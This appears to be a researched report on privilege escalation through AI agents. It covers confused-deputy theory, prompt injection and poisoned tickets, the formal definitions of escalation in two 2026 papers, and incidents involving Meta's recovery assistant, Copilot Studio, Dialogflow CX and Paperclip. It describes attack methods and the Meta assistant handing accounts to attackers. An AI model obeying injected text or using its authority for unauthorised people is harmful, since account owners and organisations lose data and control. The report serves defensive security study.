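# Privilege escalation through manipulated AI agents

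## How an agent's authority can serve the wrong person

Privilege escalation means gaining access, or the power to act, beyond what the owner of a computer system has granted. It usually begins with a software bug. A person with an ordinary account exploits the bug to reach another user's files (horizontal escalation) or to gain an administrator's rights (vertical escalation). AI agents make escalation possible without such a bug. An agent is a language model connected to tools and credentials, so its output can trigger actions in other systems. Someone who is not allowed to open a file can sometimes get an agent to open it, either by asking or by leaving text where the agent will read it.

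A hypothetical company uses an AI agent to run its IT help desk. Employees message the agent when they cannot log in, need a program installed or have a question about their leave. The model reads each message and produces either a reply or a request to use a tool. The tools are ordinary programs. One searches the ticket system, another looks things up in the human resources (HR) database, and a third resets passwords and changes group memberships. Each tool presents a credential to the system behind it, and that credential determines what the system will allow. The model itself can only produce text, so the agent's access to these systems depends entirely on whose credentials the tools use.

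### Whose rights the agent uses

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975), a tutorial whose vocabulary the field still uses, distinguishes authentication from authorisation. Authentication verifies the identity of whoever makes a request. Authorisation grants a "principal" access to certain information. A principal is the entity that holds permissions and can therefore be held to account. When an employee signs in to the chat window, the company's login service authenticates her. Authorisation determines whether she may then read a given record in the HR database.

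Most companies bundle rights into roles, such as employee, HR officer or administrator, and give each person one or more of them. After a login, the login service issues a token, a piece of data that represents an identity and a set of rights, usually for a limited time. A program sends the token with each request, and the receiving system checks it instead of asking for a password again. Many tokens work for anyone who holds them. So if the help-desk agent's tool sends the HR database a token with an HR officer's rights, the database will respond as it would to an HR officer, no matter who is typing in the chat window.

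An agent can get its rights from three places. The first is a service account, which belongs to a program and often serves many users. The help-desk agent logs in to the HR database under its own name, and the database authorises the agent. Because the same account serves both the HR officer and the trainee, it tends to collect every right that any of its users might need. Saltzer and Schroeder called a principal that several individuals share a "protection group". They defined a principal as the unit of accountability, so sharing one makes that unit the group rather than the individual. Unless the agent's operators keep a separate record, the database log will show that the help-desk agent read the salary table, but not who wanted the data.

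An agent sometimes runs with the access rights of the person who built it. Suppose an employee builds an agent, connects it to the ticket system and the HR database with her own login, and shares it with her department. Everyone who uses the agent then works with her rights, even if nobody decided that they should. If she moves to a more senior post, the agent's access may grow with hers, and her colleagues then gain access that no administrator considered giving them.

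Under delegated access, by contrast, the agent acts with the rights of the user who asked. The tool sends a token that stands for that user, so the HR database refuses the trainee through the agent just as it would refuse him directly. This is mostly the right choice for looking things up, but a help desk exists partly to do things that its users cannot do themselves. For example, an employee who has forgotten her password cannot reset it under her own authority, because she cannot prove who she is in the usual way. A help-desk agent will therefore probably need some rights of its own as well as those it borrows from users, and something has to keep the two separate.

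Standards bodies have not settled how to do that. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) put the question to industry and government. They ask how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with limited human supervision, according to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*.

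### The compiler that overwrote the bills

Mixing two kinds of authority caused trouble long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) tells a story he calls nearly true about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare had installed a compiler, a program that translates source code into machine code, in a system directory called SYSX. Anyone who ran the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler also collected statistics on how people used the programming language and wrote them to a file in SYSX. Users weren't supposed to write to that directory, so the engineers gave the compiler its own licence to write to files there.

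The company's billing records were in the same directory. One user learned the name of the billing file and gave it to the compiler as the destination for his debugging output. The operating system confirmed that the compiler had permission to write there and let it overwrite the records.

Hardy considered the possible repairs and found a problem with each. The compiler could refuse to write outside the user's own directory, but people had good reasons to send output elsewhere. It could refuse to write to SYSX, but the directory didn't have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and someone with proper access to SYSX might want output there. It could refuse to write to the billing file by name, but the programmers would then have to revise the code whenever anyone added another sensitive file. The code was correct when they wrote it, and Hardy concluded that it became wrong when the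 compiler received its licence.

He concluded that the compiler ran with authority from two sources and had no way to specify to the operating system which one to use for each output. It was supposed to write the statistics under its own licence and the debugging output under the authority of the person who had started it. The term "confused deputy" still means a program with legitimate authority that someone induces to use that authority for a person who lacks it.

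The help-desk agent fits the description if it runs on a service account. Suppose an employee asks it for everyone's salaries. The agent's tool passes the request to the HR database, which checks the service account's permissions and returns the salaries. The check worked as designed, but it tested the agent's right to see the salaries rather than the employee's. Saltzer and Schroeder's design principles include "complete mediation", the rule that a system must check every access to every object for authority. They added that the rule requires a foolproof way to identify the source of each request. The database can't identify which employee is behind a request that comes through a shared service account.

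Another of their principles is least privilege: every program and every user should work with the smallest set of rights that the job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder justified it mainly as a limit on the damage from an accident or error, and noted that it also leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. At the help desk, an agent that only resets passwords should have no access to salaries. This is good advice, but Hardy's story shows its limits. If Tymshare had let the compiler write to no file in SYSX except the statistics file, the bills would have survived. But a user could still have ruined the statistics by naming that file as the destination for debugging output, and Hardy warned his readers not to forget it. Narrower rights reduce the damage a confused deputy can do, but a user can still trick it into misusing the rights it keeps.

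Tymshare's repair was a new system call that let the compiler choose between its two authorities. Some applications soon needed more than two, and the last time Hardy wrote down the conditions for a program to open a file, they took fourteen logical operators. He came to prefer capabilities. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and authorises its holder to use it. The user would give the compiler a capability for the output file, and the compiler would hold a separate one for the statistics. A user with no capability for the bills would have none to give. Delegated access follows part of this idea, since the user's authority is sent with the request, but it is much less precise because a user's token commonly gives access to everything the user may open, rather than to a single file.

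Quarkslab, a security firm, reproduced the confused deputy problem with a language model by building a deliberately flawed medical assistant that lets patients ask about their own records. The model could call a tool that took a patient's number and returned the file without checking who was logged in. Signed in as one patient, the testers asked for another patient's history and got it. They then added a line to the model's standing instructions limiting it to the logged-in patient's records. This blocked the direct request, but the assistant released the records again after reading a web page that contained a hidden request for them. The testers stopped that attack by changing the tool to check the requested record against the user of the current session. This check worked even with the original, weaker instructions in place.

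This proof of concept shows that the attack can work, but it used a deliberately vulnerable application and a small model from 2024, and it reports single successes without success rates. The argument does not depend on the model's quality. A better model might have refused to follow the hidden note more often, but the repaired tool does not rely on the model's judgement. Quarkslab conclude that the confused deputy is an authorisation problem and not an AI problem. That seems right when patients request other patients' files, but less clearly so when the user is authorised to do what the attacker wants.

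### Text that works as a command

Prompt injection is text placed in an agent's input that makes the agent follow an attacker's instructions. It works because a model receives the operator's standing instructions, the user's message and any document a tool has fetched as one run of text. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* quotes the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), which explains that inside the model there are no "data" or "instructions", only the next token (fragment of text) to predict.

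The name "prompt injection" recalls SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a form field. Programmers can prevent SQL injection by sending the commands and the data to the database separately. The NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have such a complete fix. Its *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* proposes treating the attack instead as the exploitation of an "inherently confusable deputy". The Record, a news site that covered the warning, adds that the traditional ways to fix a confused deputy do not apply to language models. That is fair if it refers only to the model, but it goes too far if it refers to the whole agent, since a traditional session check in the tool was enough to protect Quarkslab's patients.

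In direct prompt injection, the user types the injected text. *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (Siu, He and colleagues, 2026) reserves the term for requests that put the user's wishes above the system operator's instructions, as when a customer tells a service agent to disregard its rules and explain how the company calculates its prices. The employee who asks for all the salaries may get them without overriding any instructions if nobody has told the agent that salaries are confidential.

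Indirect prompt injection arrives in material that the agent fetches while it works. The Record describes a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the recruiter's software to approve it. Siu and colleagues count an outside instruction as an injection only if it comes from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action does not serve the user's task. In their example, a cookery agent following a recipe from a website should obey the recipe's instruction about how hot the oven should be. An agent summarising email should not obey a message that tells it to send the customer list to a stranger, because doing so does not serve the user's task.

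In a second-order attack, the attacker stores the text in a record, and it takes effect later, when an agent reads the record for somebody else. At the help desk, the record is a ticket, which any employee may file, and the agent that reads it may be working for an administrator. A demonstration on ServiceNow, a platform companies use to run their help desks, worked this way. The attacker needs only an ordinary employee's rights and may not be at a computer when the attack takes effect.

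One experiment in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) follows this pattern, though the paper does not use the term. In a simulated smart home, guests could leave messages, but only the owner could admit people through the front door. The owner asked the agent to give his daughter access and said that her ID was in a recent message. An attacker had added text to that message to substitute the attacker's ID for hers. The agent ran under CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the sequence of tool calls from the user's request alone and a second, quarantined model handles untrusted text. The added text did not change the plan, which was to read the message and then grant access, but the agent granted access to the attacker instead of the daughter.

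Checking the owner's rights would not have helped here, because the owner is allowed to admit anyone. A list of permitted tools would not have helped either, because the agent used a permitted tool and only the argument of the call was wrong.

### Two definitions, tried on two requests

Researchers have tried to state exactly when an agent has overstepped, and two attempts from 2026 give different answers. Siu and colleagues write permissions as a set R of ordered pairs. The pair (user, calendar) belongs to R if that user may access that calendar, and the agent has pairs of its own. When the agent accesses some target, it is acting as a confused deputy if

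(user, target) ∉ R and (agent, target) ∈ R,

where "user" means the authenticated person who started the task. In words: the user may not, the agent may, and the agent does it for the user.

Ji and colleagues, who wanted a foundation for SEAgent, their system of mandatory access control (rules that an organisation sets centrally and enforces outside the agent), begin from the request. For a request q they take T_q to be the minimal set of actions needed to fulfil it. The set covers tool calls and messages to other agents, together with their arguments. An action τ is privilege escalation if

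τ ∉ T_q.

This applies least privilege to one request at a time. It catches the smart-home attack because it takes arguments into account, and T_q includes granting access to the daughter's ID but not to the attacker's.

Siu and colleagues give the example of an employee who asks the help-desk agent to show everyone's salaries. Under their definition, an agent that answers is a confused deputy, as intended, because it has a right to the HR database and the employee does not. The other definition, read literally, permits the request. The agent must read all salaries to fulfil it, so that action lies inside T_q, and nothing in the formula refers to what the employee may see.

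Ji and colleagues include malicious users among their attackers and defend against them by keeping different users' conversations and histories separate. That suits their test, in which a guest's words get mixed into the owner's request and the owner's intention serves as a baseline. But the employee who asks for salaries is the only user in the conversation and intends exactly what he typed. T_q could be defined to exclude anything the user has no right to, but the definition would then depend on the user's permissions as well as the request.

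In the second request, an administrator asks the agent to summarise the open tickets. One ticket, from a junior employee, contains text that tells the agent to add that employee to the administrators' group, and the agent does so. This is clearly escalation under Ji and colleagues' definition, because summarising tickets requires reading them but not changing any group. The confused-deputy formula does not count it as escalation, because the administrator started the task and has the right to change the group, so the first condition is not met.

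Siu and colleagues have another category, indirect prompt injection, that should catch this attack if the ticket counts as an unauthenticated source. That is uncertain inside a company, because they treat files as unauthenticated and logged-in users as authenticated, and a ticket is a file written by a colleague who may be logged in at the time. Their overall test of security is safer to rely on, because it requires every action to serve the user's task, whoever prompted it, and making someone an administrator does not serve a summary. The salary request meets that requirement, since reading salaries is exactly the employee's task, but it fails a separate condition of the test, that information may flow only where R permits.

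The disagreement over the poisoned ticket is about who counts as the "user". Hardy's notion concerns authority used for someone who lacks it, and here the person who benefits is whoever wrote the ticket. If that person is treated as the user, the formula covers both requests, because in each case the agent acted on the words of an employee who lacked a right that the agent had. Applying the formula this way requires establishing whose words caused the action. Siu and colleagues include a function for this, which they call instruction attribution, but they acknowledge that it describes an ideal. Tracing an action back to the text that produced it is an unsolved problem in the study of how models work, and current methods give only coarse approximations.

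Ji and colleagues use "confused deputy" more narrowly than Hardy, only for cases where one agent misleads another. In their example, a search agent from an outside supplier tells a trusted smart-lock agent to open the door. Hardy's definition also covers the help-desk agent that reads out the salaries, even though no second agent is involved.

Both formulas can also flag innocent behaviour. In the case of the forgotten password, the employee has no right to write to the password system, but the agent does, and resetting her password is its job. To keep the first formula from flagging this as an attack, the company has to enter in R that she may reset her own password through the agent. A program can properly do for people what they may not do directly. Saltzer and Schroeder already described "protected subsystems", through which an owner could let others have the average of the data in a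 file without access to the data. But the formula's accuracy depends on the company's record of who may have what done for them, and most lists of permissions don't include that.

Ji and colleagues call T_q "oracle-defined" and often unknown in advance. The minimal set may also not be unique, since there may be two equally short ways to fulfil a request. Taken literally, the definition counts every unnecessary step as an escalation, even a needless look at the office calendar. They limit this problem by assuming that agents overstep only when hostile input prompts them, though the formula itself does not need that assumption.

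The problem is even harder if the administrator asks the agent to work through the open tickets and fix what it can, because the tickets are then part of the task. Some of them will legitimately request a change of group, and the agent cannot tell from the administrator's words alone which changes belong to T_q. That depends on whether the person who filed each ticket was entitled to request the change, so the second definition has to rely on the permissions that the first one starts from.

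## Meta's support assistant and 20,225 Instagram accounts

Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave an AI assistant the job of helping people get back into their accounts, which the company had struggled with for years. In 2024, 41 US attorneys general urged Meta to do more about hijacked accounts because users who got no help from the company were turning to them instead, according to NAAG, their national association. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) quotes Meta's December 2025 announcement of the assistant, which promised "faster and simpler" recovery. In March 2026, Meta announced that every Facebook and Instagram account would get the assistant and that it would be able to reset passwords, according to 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*.

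Resetting other people's passwords is an administrator's power. Anyone who can trigger a reset for any account and choose where the link goes can take over every account that has no further protection. As with the forgotten password at the help desk, delegated access can't limit this power, so the recovery service has to act on its own authority. Its main safeguard is requiring evidence of ownership before a reset. For most online services, that evidence is control of a mailbox the owner registered earlier.

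### What Meta reported

The fullest official account is Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general. Its wording matches the passages that journalists quoted from Meta's letter to Maine. Locked-out users could ask Meta's recovery tool, High Touch Support, to email them a password reset link. The system should have rejected the request if the address the user supplied differed from the one on the account. It did not properly verify the match, so it sent links to addresses that had never belonged to the accounts.

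The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery of it to 31 May, 44 days later. They list 20,225 people affected, including 30 in Maine.

An intruder could see the owner's contact details, date of birth, direct messages, activity history, and connected accounts and services. Meta told the attorneys general that it did not know what, if anything, intruders had read. According to IBTimes UK's *The Chatbot Asked No Questions* (2026), Meta spokesman Andy Stone nevertheless rejected a claim that the attack had exposed world leaders' private messages as "totally false".

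Some of the intruders wanted attention and put pro-Iranian images and messages on the dormant Obama White House account and the account of the US Space Force's chief master sergeant (Krebs on Security, 2026). Others wanted short usernames, which sell for high prices. Isaac and Tan (2026), in *In AI blunder, more than 34,000 Instagram accounts were attacked*, cite internal Meta documents showing that more than 3,500 usernames were changed.

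Meta wrote that it disabled the support tool on the day it identified the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and required the holders of affected accounts to authenticate again. But internal documents quoted by Isaac and Tan describe a smaller step, a decision to "leave all products on" and pause one experiment, a chat for people who had forgotten their Instagram passwords. Other "entrypoints" stayed open. Meta may have closed one route into the assistant and referred to that route as the tool in its letter to the attorneys general. The letter can easily be read to mean that Meta had switched off the whole chatbot, and Whittaker (2026) reported it that way in *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*.

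It is also unclear when the attacks stopped. Stone announced on 1 June that Meta had resolved the issue, but The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta's AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* mentions reports of further takeovers after the announcement.

### Proof of the wrong thing

The hackers' videos suggest that the service made some checks, but none that established who owned the account. One check used location, so the attackers used a VPN to make their connection appear to come from near the account's owner. Engadget pointed out that Meta had promoted its recognition of familiar devices and locations when it announced the assistant.

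Another check was a verification code, which the assistant sent to the address the attacker had supplied. TechCrunch's *Hackers hijacked Instagram accounts by tricking Meta AI support chatbot* (2026) confirmed that the mailbox shown in one video had received the code. Returning the code proved only that the attacker could read that mailbox. It would have been good evidence of account ownership if the address had already been on the account.

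According to press reports, the assistant next attached the new address to the victim's account and then allowed a reset, whereas Meta mentions only a link sent to an address that was not on the account. If the assistant could also change the address on file, that action needs its own ownership check. Otherwise, an attacker could change the address first and then pass the repaired reset check.

### Meta's explanation and its critics'

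Meta blamed "a bug in a separate code path" rather than the AI, writing, "The tool itself worked properly and functioned as intended." Stone told the New York Times that some back-end checks had failed. Stack Overflow's *AI agents are a confused deputy with the keys to your kingdom* describes the assistant as a confused deputy that carried out permitted operations for whoever was talking to it.

These explanations conflict less than they seem to, since both place the missing comparison outside the model. Meta's explains why the system accepted an address it should have rejected. The confused-deputy explanation covers why one failed comparison was enough, because the service had authority over everyone's password and nothing else reliably ensured that it used that authority only for the account's owner.

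Meta's claim that the tool worked as intended only holds if "the tool" is defined narrowly. Meta offered the service so that users could recover their own accounts, and it failed to do that job when it didn't establish whose account it was recovering, whichever code path contains the bug. Meta has not said publicly whether the check was missing from this path or present but faulty. The few lines of code that Stack Overflow published to illustrate the flaw are a reconstruction, not Meta's code.

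Experts who spoke to Reuters called the attack prompt injection (*High-profile Meta AI chatbot breach spotlights security risks of automation*, 2026). That label fits poorly, because nothing published shows that Meta had told the assistant to refuse a new address, so the attackers may have had no instruction to override. In *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, Willison (2026) thought the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, and advised companies not to connect a support bot to a function that can hand over an account in one step. Brian Westnedge of the security firm Red Sift described the flaw more accurately when he told Reuters that the model had "privileged actions without privileged access controls".

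Deception matters when an agent decides whether to act on a request and an attacker supplies something that changes that decision, as the hidden request on a web page did with Quarkslab's medical assistant. An attacker doesn't need to deceive a service that never checks authorisation, because it will act on the request whether or not it comes from the owner.

The Instagram attackers lied by presenting other people's accounts as their own and disguising their location. But the false location was aimed at Instagram's automated account protections, and according to Meta, ordinary software should have checked the claim of ownership. The case is therefore mostly an example of a service failing to check. Engin Kirda, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Reuters that scammers now target agents as they once targeted people. That fairly describes the conversation with the assistant,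 but it leaves out the failed ownership check.

### Whether a more cautious model would have helped

A more cautious model might have stopped some of the takeovers. Stack Overflow argues that a more capable model would have handed over the same accounts, but also that a human support worker would have sensed something wrong when a stranger redirected a celebrity's recovery email. These claims are in tension, because a model might also detect what a support worker would notice. Either ought to flag a request to move the Obama White House account to a new email address as suspicious.

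Most people's accounts offer no such clue. A thief's request looks the same as one from an owner who has lost access to her old mailbox. Both give a username and a new address, return the code and appear to be in the right area. A model with no further information can refuse both, which defeats the purpose of the service, or ask for more proof, which another program must then verify. Human judgement isn't dependable either. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that attackers also talk human support staff into giving up accounts.

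If the system had correctly compared the requested address with the one on file, it could not have sent a reset link to a stranger's mailbox, even if the model had agreed to every request. The result of such a check does not depend on what the model writes. But an owner who has lost access to her mailbox will also fail the check. Krebs on Security quotes a security blog that lists relinking a lost email address among the assistant's tasks. If Meta wants to keep that service, it will need some evidence of ownership besides a match with the address on file.

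Testing the model's answers would probably not have exposed the bug. Help Net Security's *Hackers used Meta's AI support system to hijack over 20,000 Instagram accounts* (2026) quotes Meta as saying in March that it was "rigorously testing" its AI systems to protect against bias and ensure consistency and accuracy. An assistant can meet all of these goals and still send a reset link to the wrong person. To find the bug, a tester had to request a reset with an address that was not on the account and check where the link went.

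### Two-factor authentication, dates and numbers

Early reports disagreed about whether the attack worked on accounts with two-factor authentication (2FA), which requires a password and a second proof of identity, such as a code from the owner's phone. Engadget cited security researchers who said that accounts with 2FA had also been hijacked, and The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* reported that the attackers bypassed 2FA entirely. Meta wrote that an intruder could log in only if the owner had not enabled 2FA. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers who released the video also said that their method failed on accounts with 2FA.

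The evidence favours Meta here. The hackers had no obvious reason to understate what they could do, and Engadget gives no example of an account with 2FA that was taken over. Some of the confusion may come from the emailed verification code. Futurism's *Pretty Please* says the attackers completed 2FA by changing the email address, but a code sent to a newly supplied address is part of the recovery process, not a second factor that the owner had set up. Meta's count doesn't settle the matter because it includes only accounts without 2FA, so it would leave out any others that were taken over.

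The dates are harder to reconcile. Engadget, citing 404 Media, reported that Telegram users had been discussing the flaw since March. Krebs on Security dated the wider spread of the method to 31 May. Both can be true if a small group knew of the flaw early, began using it by 17 April and could no longer keep it secret at the end of May. The New York Times changed its date for the hackers' discovery of the bug from March to May. GigaLaw's *Hackers Exploit Instagram Bug to Change Passwords for 34,000 Accounts* preserves the March version, while the later text by Isaac and Tan has May. A first discovery in May would contradict the April date in the Maine filing.

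How badly Meta's monitoring failed also depends on when the takeovers happened. Stack Overflow suggests that someone should have noticed the same privileged action recurring for unrelated accounts. Spread evenly over 44 days, 20,225 accounts would be about 460 a day. But Meta has published no daily figures, and if most of the takeovers happened in the last weekend, there was much less to notice before then.

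Whittaker wrote that Meta had notified "at least" 20,225 people, but both the notification and the "at least" are doubtful. The Maine filing gives 19 June as the date for notifying users, two weeks after Meta wrote to the states, although Instagram had reportedly begun sending some of them password-reset notices earlier. Meta described its Nebraska count of 37 as an upper bound, because the real owners may have accessed some of the accounts themselves. The same caution probably applies to the total in the Maine filing, which The Decoder gave as both "up to 20,225" and "at least 20,225".

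Isaac and Tan report a larger total, roughly 34,000 affected accounts, of which hackers breached 20,000. They do not explain the other 14,000. The attackers may have reset the passwords on these accounts but been blocked by 2FA, since Meta's count for the attorneys general excludes such accounts.

The count of 20,225 may well include users outside the US, although Claim Depot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) describes them all as American. The Maine listing does not specify a country, and Maine and Nebraska have about 1% of the US population but only 67 of the people counted, or about 0.3%.

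The documented legal consequences so far are slight. Meta sent notices to several states. Class Action U, a website that recruits claimants, invited affected users to join a possible class action, but the invitation does not show that anyone has sued. A separate US case concerns Facebook users whom hackers locked out of their accounts. Meta was still asking the court to dismiss it on 30 June, according to MLex's *Meta files reply for dismissing amended US claims over hackers' actions* (2026), and the dispute is partly about whether Meta's terms guarantee that users can delete their content at any time.

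## Shared agents that lend out their builder's or platform's rights

The Instagram attackers were strangers who got a public service to act on accounts they didn't own. Inside a company, someone can gain extra rights without deceiving the model, simply by asking an ordinary question of an agent that runs on a colleague's access. Someone who can edit an agent may gain even more, because the platform that runs it has its own rights.

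### Copilot Studio and its makers' credentials

Microsoft's Copilot Studio lets office workers build agents with little or no programming. When an agent's builder, whom Microsoft calls its maker, adds a tool such as a link to a ticket system or to SharePoint (Microsoft's document store), they have to choose whose account the tool will use. End-user credentials give delegated access, so each person signs in to the connected service with their own account. With maker-provided credentials, also called author authentication, the agent uses the maker's login for everybody. Microsoft warns in its documentation that users might then do things "that only the maker's account is permitted to do".

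The security researcher Michael Bargury demonstrated this on his blog, mbgsec (2023), with an agent he called HackerBot. He connected it to a highly restricted SharePoint site, and people who had not signed in could then get it to list the site's files and reveal their contents. Bargury had logged in while building the bot, and Microsoft stored a token from that login and reused it when the bot needed access. The default setting at the time did not require users to log in, so he had not turned off any protection. Because he built the bot to show what the settings allowed, it is not evidence of how companies had used them.

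New agents now require a Microsoft login unless the maker chooses otherwise, according to Microsoft's description of its security scan. The login keeps strangers out, but the agent's tools may still use the maker's rights. If they do, a signed-in trainee can use the agent to read SharePoint files that he isn't allowed to open directly.

BeyondTrust's *Inside Copilot Studio* gives the example of a bot that answers questions on Slack, a workplace chat service, about tickets in Jira, a program for tracking work. If the bot uses its maker's credentials and everyone on Slack can talk to it, guest subcontractors who normally see only a few channels can use her access too. They can use it only through the tools she attached to the bot, so a tool that reports the status of one ticket gives them much less access than one that searches every project she can open.

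Makers can easily misjudge how much access they are lending. Bargury (2024) pointed out in the conference talk *15 Ways to Break Your Copilot* that an agent connected to an internal site gets every page beneath the link, including pages added later. A maker may therefore give colleagues access to documents that did not exist when she shared the agent.

Microsoft (2026) lists ten common mistakes and describes a help-desk agent much like the hypothetical one at the start of this report. A member of the support team connects the agent to an internal database and decides that it needs no login because only employees will use it. The agent has more than half of the ten problems. Microsoft says it repeatedly sees such configurations in real organisations, and BeyondTrust says the same of maker credentials, but neither gives counts.

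Some makers have good reasons to share their access. In *How can I publish a CoPilot from Studio*, Duffy (2026) asked on a Microsoft forum how his team, who would not have their own ServiceNow connections, could use his read-only one. This would be privilege escalation if he was not entitled to share what he could read. ServiceNow's administrators had given access to him and not to his team, but maker credentials let him extend it to the team without asking the administrators.

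The subcontractor who asks the Jira bot about a ticket is using it as its maker intended. In a demonstration by the security firm Tenable, by contrast, researchers used prompt injection to make a Copilot Studio agent break its instructions, disclose other customers' records and book a free holiday.

### Which default applies

Sources disagree about whose credentials Copilot Studio uses by default. BeyondTrust reports that it often preselects maker-provided credentials when someone sets up a tool. Microsoft's page on the security scan says that connectors (links to other services) and flows (automated sequences of steps) use user authentication by default, and that makers who change this get a warning. Microsoft's list of mistakes says that tools use end-user credentials by default, but also that makers may end up with author authentication because it is the default for "certain tools".

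Some of the confusion arises because the option that Copilot Studio preselects for a tool is a separate setting from the range of options that administrators allow. According to Microsoft's documentation on maker credentials, both credential types are enabled by default, which means only that a maker may choose either.

The default option may also have changed. Duffy wrote in January 2026 that Copilot Studio now prompted his colleagues for their own credentials, whereas a few weeks earlier it had only shown him a warning that publishing would use his. This is one user's report, but it would fit a move towards end-user credentials around the end of 2025. BeyondTrust may have tested an older version or one of the exceptions. A safer default for new tools would not necessarily change agents already published.

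Administrators can now block maker-provided credentials. Microsoft first planned to release this control on 30 October 2025, according to PUPUWEB's *MC1168268 Microsoft Copilot Studio* (2025). A later notice republished by itelio gives 25 August 2026 for general availability. The block is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, it applies immediately to every agent in the chosen environment, the container in which a company groups its agents and their data.

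The block also stops agents that run on a schedule or in the background, because nobody is present to sign in. A company that relies on such agents can keep them in a separate environment, but they will still need credentials. In July 2026, Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM566873* (2026) listed a narrower control as still in development. It would detect agents that rely on maker credentials and prevent people from sharing those agents, so makers could still use their own logins while building.

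Microsoft 365 Roadmap's *RM569475* (2026) describes an Editor role that lets another maker change, share and publish an agent. An Editor could presumably share the agent with people its original maker never had in mind, while its tools kept using the original maker's login.

Pluto Security found a related problem with subagents, which are helpers that a main agent can call on. A maker can add a subagent to an agent that another team built, and that team's makers cannot read the subagent's instructions with their default role. The main agent can still pass the subagent's output to users, so the person who built the main agent may not know everything it will tell them.

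### One edit permission in Dialogflow CX

Google's Dialogflow CX is a platform for building customer-service chatbots. In July 2026, the security firm Varonis reported that someone with permission to edit one agent could take over others in the same Google Cloud project, the unit in which a company groups its cloud resources. Varonis shared the finding first with Axios, which covered it in *Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations* (2026). Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026) gives the details.

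Developers write procedures called Playbooks for a Dialogflow agent and can add short Python programs called Code Blocks. A company could let a developer update the Playbooks of only one agent. But Google ran the Code Blocks of all of a project's agents in one environment, and Varonis found no restrictions on what the code could do there. A Code Block in one agent could overwrite the program that ran the other agents' Code Blocks.

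Once its own version of that program was in place, Varonis could read conversations and copy them to an outside server. It could also make the agents send any text it chose, such as a request to log in again, which a customer would think came from the company.

Google's permission check worked as designed and confirmed that the developer could edit that one agent. But no barrier separated the agent's code from the program the other agents depended on. A more cautious model would not have prevented the attack, because the excess right belonged to the shared environment, which could change its own system files and let any code running inside it do the same.

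According to The Hacker News (2026), the attack reached other agents in the same Google Cloud Platform (GCP) project that also used Code Blocks. Varonis writes that attackers could take control of "every agent in the same GCP project", but its description of the shared environment supports only the narrower claim. The Hacker News adds that the attacker would realistically be a malicious insider or someone who had compromised a developer's account, so the flaw was much harder to exploit than Meta's. It mattered most where a company had trusted someone with a minor chatbot and kept a more sensitive one in the same project.

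Varonis also found that the shared environment could connect to any server on the internet. Customers can set up a network perimeter to stop data from leaving their project, but Google's environment was outside it. Code running there could also obtain access tokens for one of Google's service accounts. The account had few privileges, but Varonis described this access as a design flaw that would become serious if Google gave the account more.

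Varonis reported the vulnerability in November 2025. Google issued a first fix in April 2026 and fully resolved the issue in June, but Varonis doesn't explain what Google changed. Varonis says that both companies recommended that customers check past Playbook updates for suspicious changes. Varonis tested the attack only in its own environment and knew of no attackers who had used it before the fix.

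Earlier flaws in Dialogflow gave people who could edit an agent wider access. Tenable (2025) found that some tools ran as the Dialogflow service agent, an account with broad permissions across Google's cloud services. People who could edit tools could use this account to run certain cloud programs they had no permission to run. NVD's *CVE-2025-12952* records a similar flaw in webhooks, the calls an agent makes to outside programs. Developers who could edit webhooks could extend their rights from one agent to the whole project until Google fixed the flaw in February 2025.

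The service agent was a confused deputy in these earlier flaws, but in the Varonis attack the intruder replaced the program that held the authority instead of misdirecting it.

### Paperclip's two ways to create a company

Paperclip is an open-source program for running what its developers call "zero-human companies", groups of AI agents that divide work among themselves. One installation can host several companies. Some agents are designed to launch programs on the server, so anyone who can create and start such an agent can run code with the server's rights.

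*Breaking the Paperclip* (Layani, 2026) reported how a stranger could do this on an installation with default registration settings. Layani works for Oasis Security, which sells software for managing agents' access. The flaw, CVE-2026-41679, received 10.0, the highest score on the standard severity scale.

Paperclip let anyone register without confirming an email address. A new user could then request a long-lasting access key and approve the request themselves. The key gave "board" access. Paperclip correctly required an instance administrator, someone with authority over the whole installation, to create a company directly. But it required only board access to import a company from a file, which also created a new company.

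The imported file could define agents and the commands they would run. The person who imported it became a member of the new company. Before starting an agent, Paperclip then checked only whether the user had access to that agent's company. The importer passed this check legitimately, because the import had just granted that access.

In the technical report, Layani attributes the flaw to treating an import as a transfer of data when it installed something that could run. Paperclip's developers fixed it by applying the same check to both the preview and the import. Importing a new company now requires an instance administrator, and importing into an existing company requires access to that company. Strangers can still register accounts but can no longer use them to exploit the flaw. The developers also restricted which kinds of agent an import may contain and sent new agents for approval where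 a company requires it.

Layani's report appeared in August, almost four months after the flaw became public. GitLab's *CVE-2026-41679* (2026) dates the advisory to 10 April, and MITRE's *Paperclip Vulnerable to Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution via Import Authorization Bypass* (2026) dates the official record to 23 April. Layani gives 2026.416.0 as the first repaired version. Layani told SC Media that a takeover could expose far more than Paperclip itself, because agent platforms often hold credentials for other systems.

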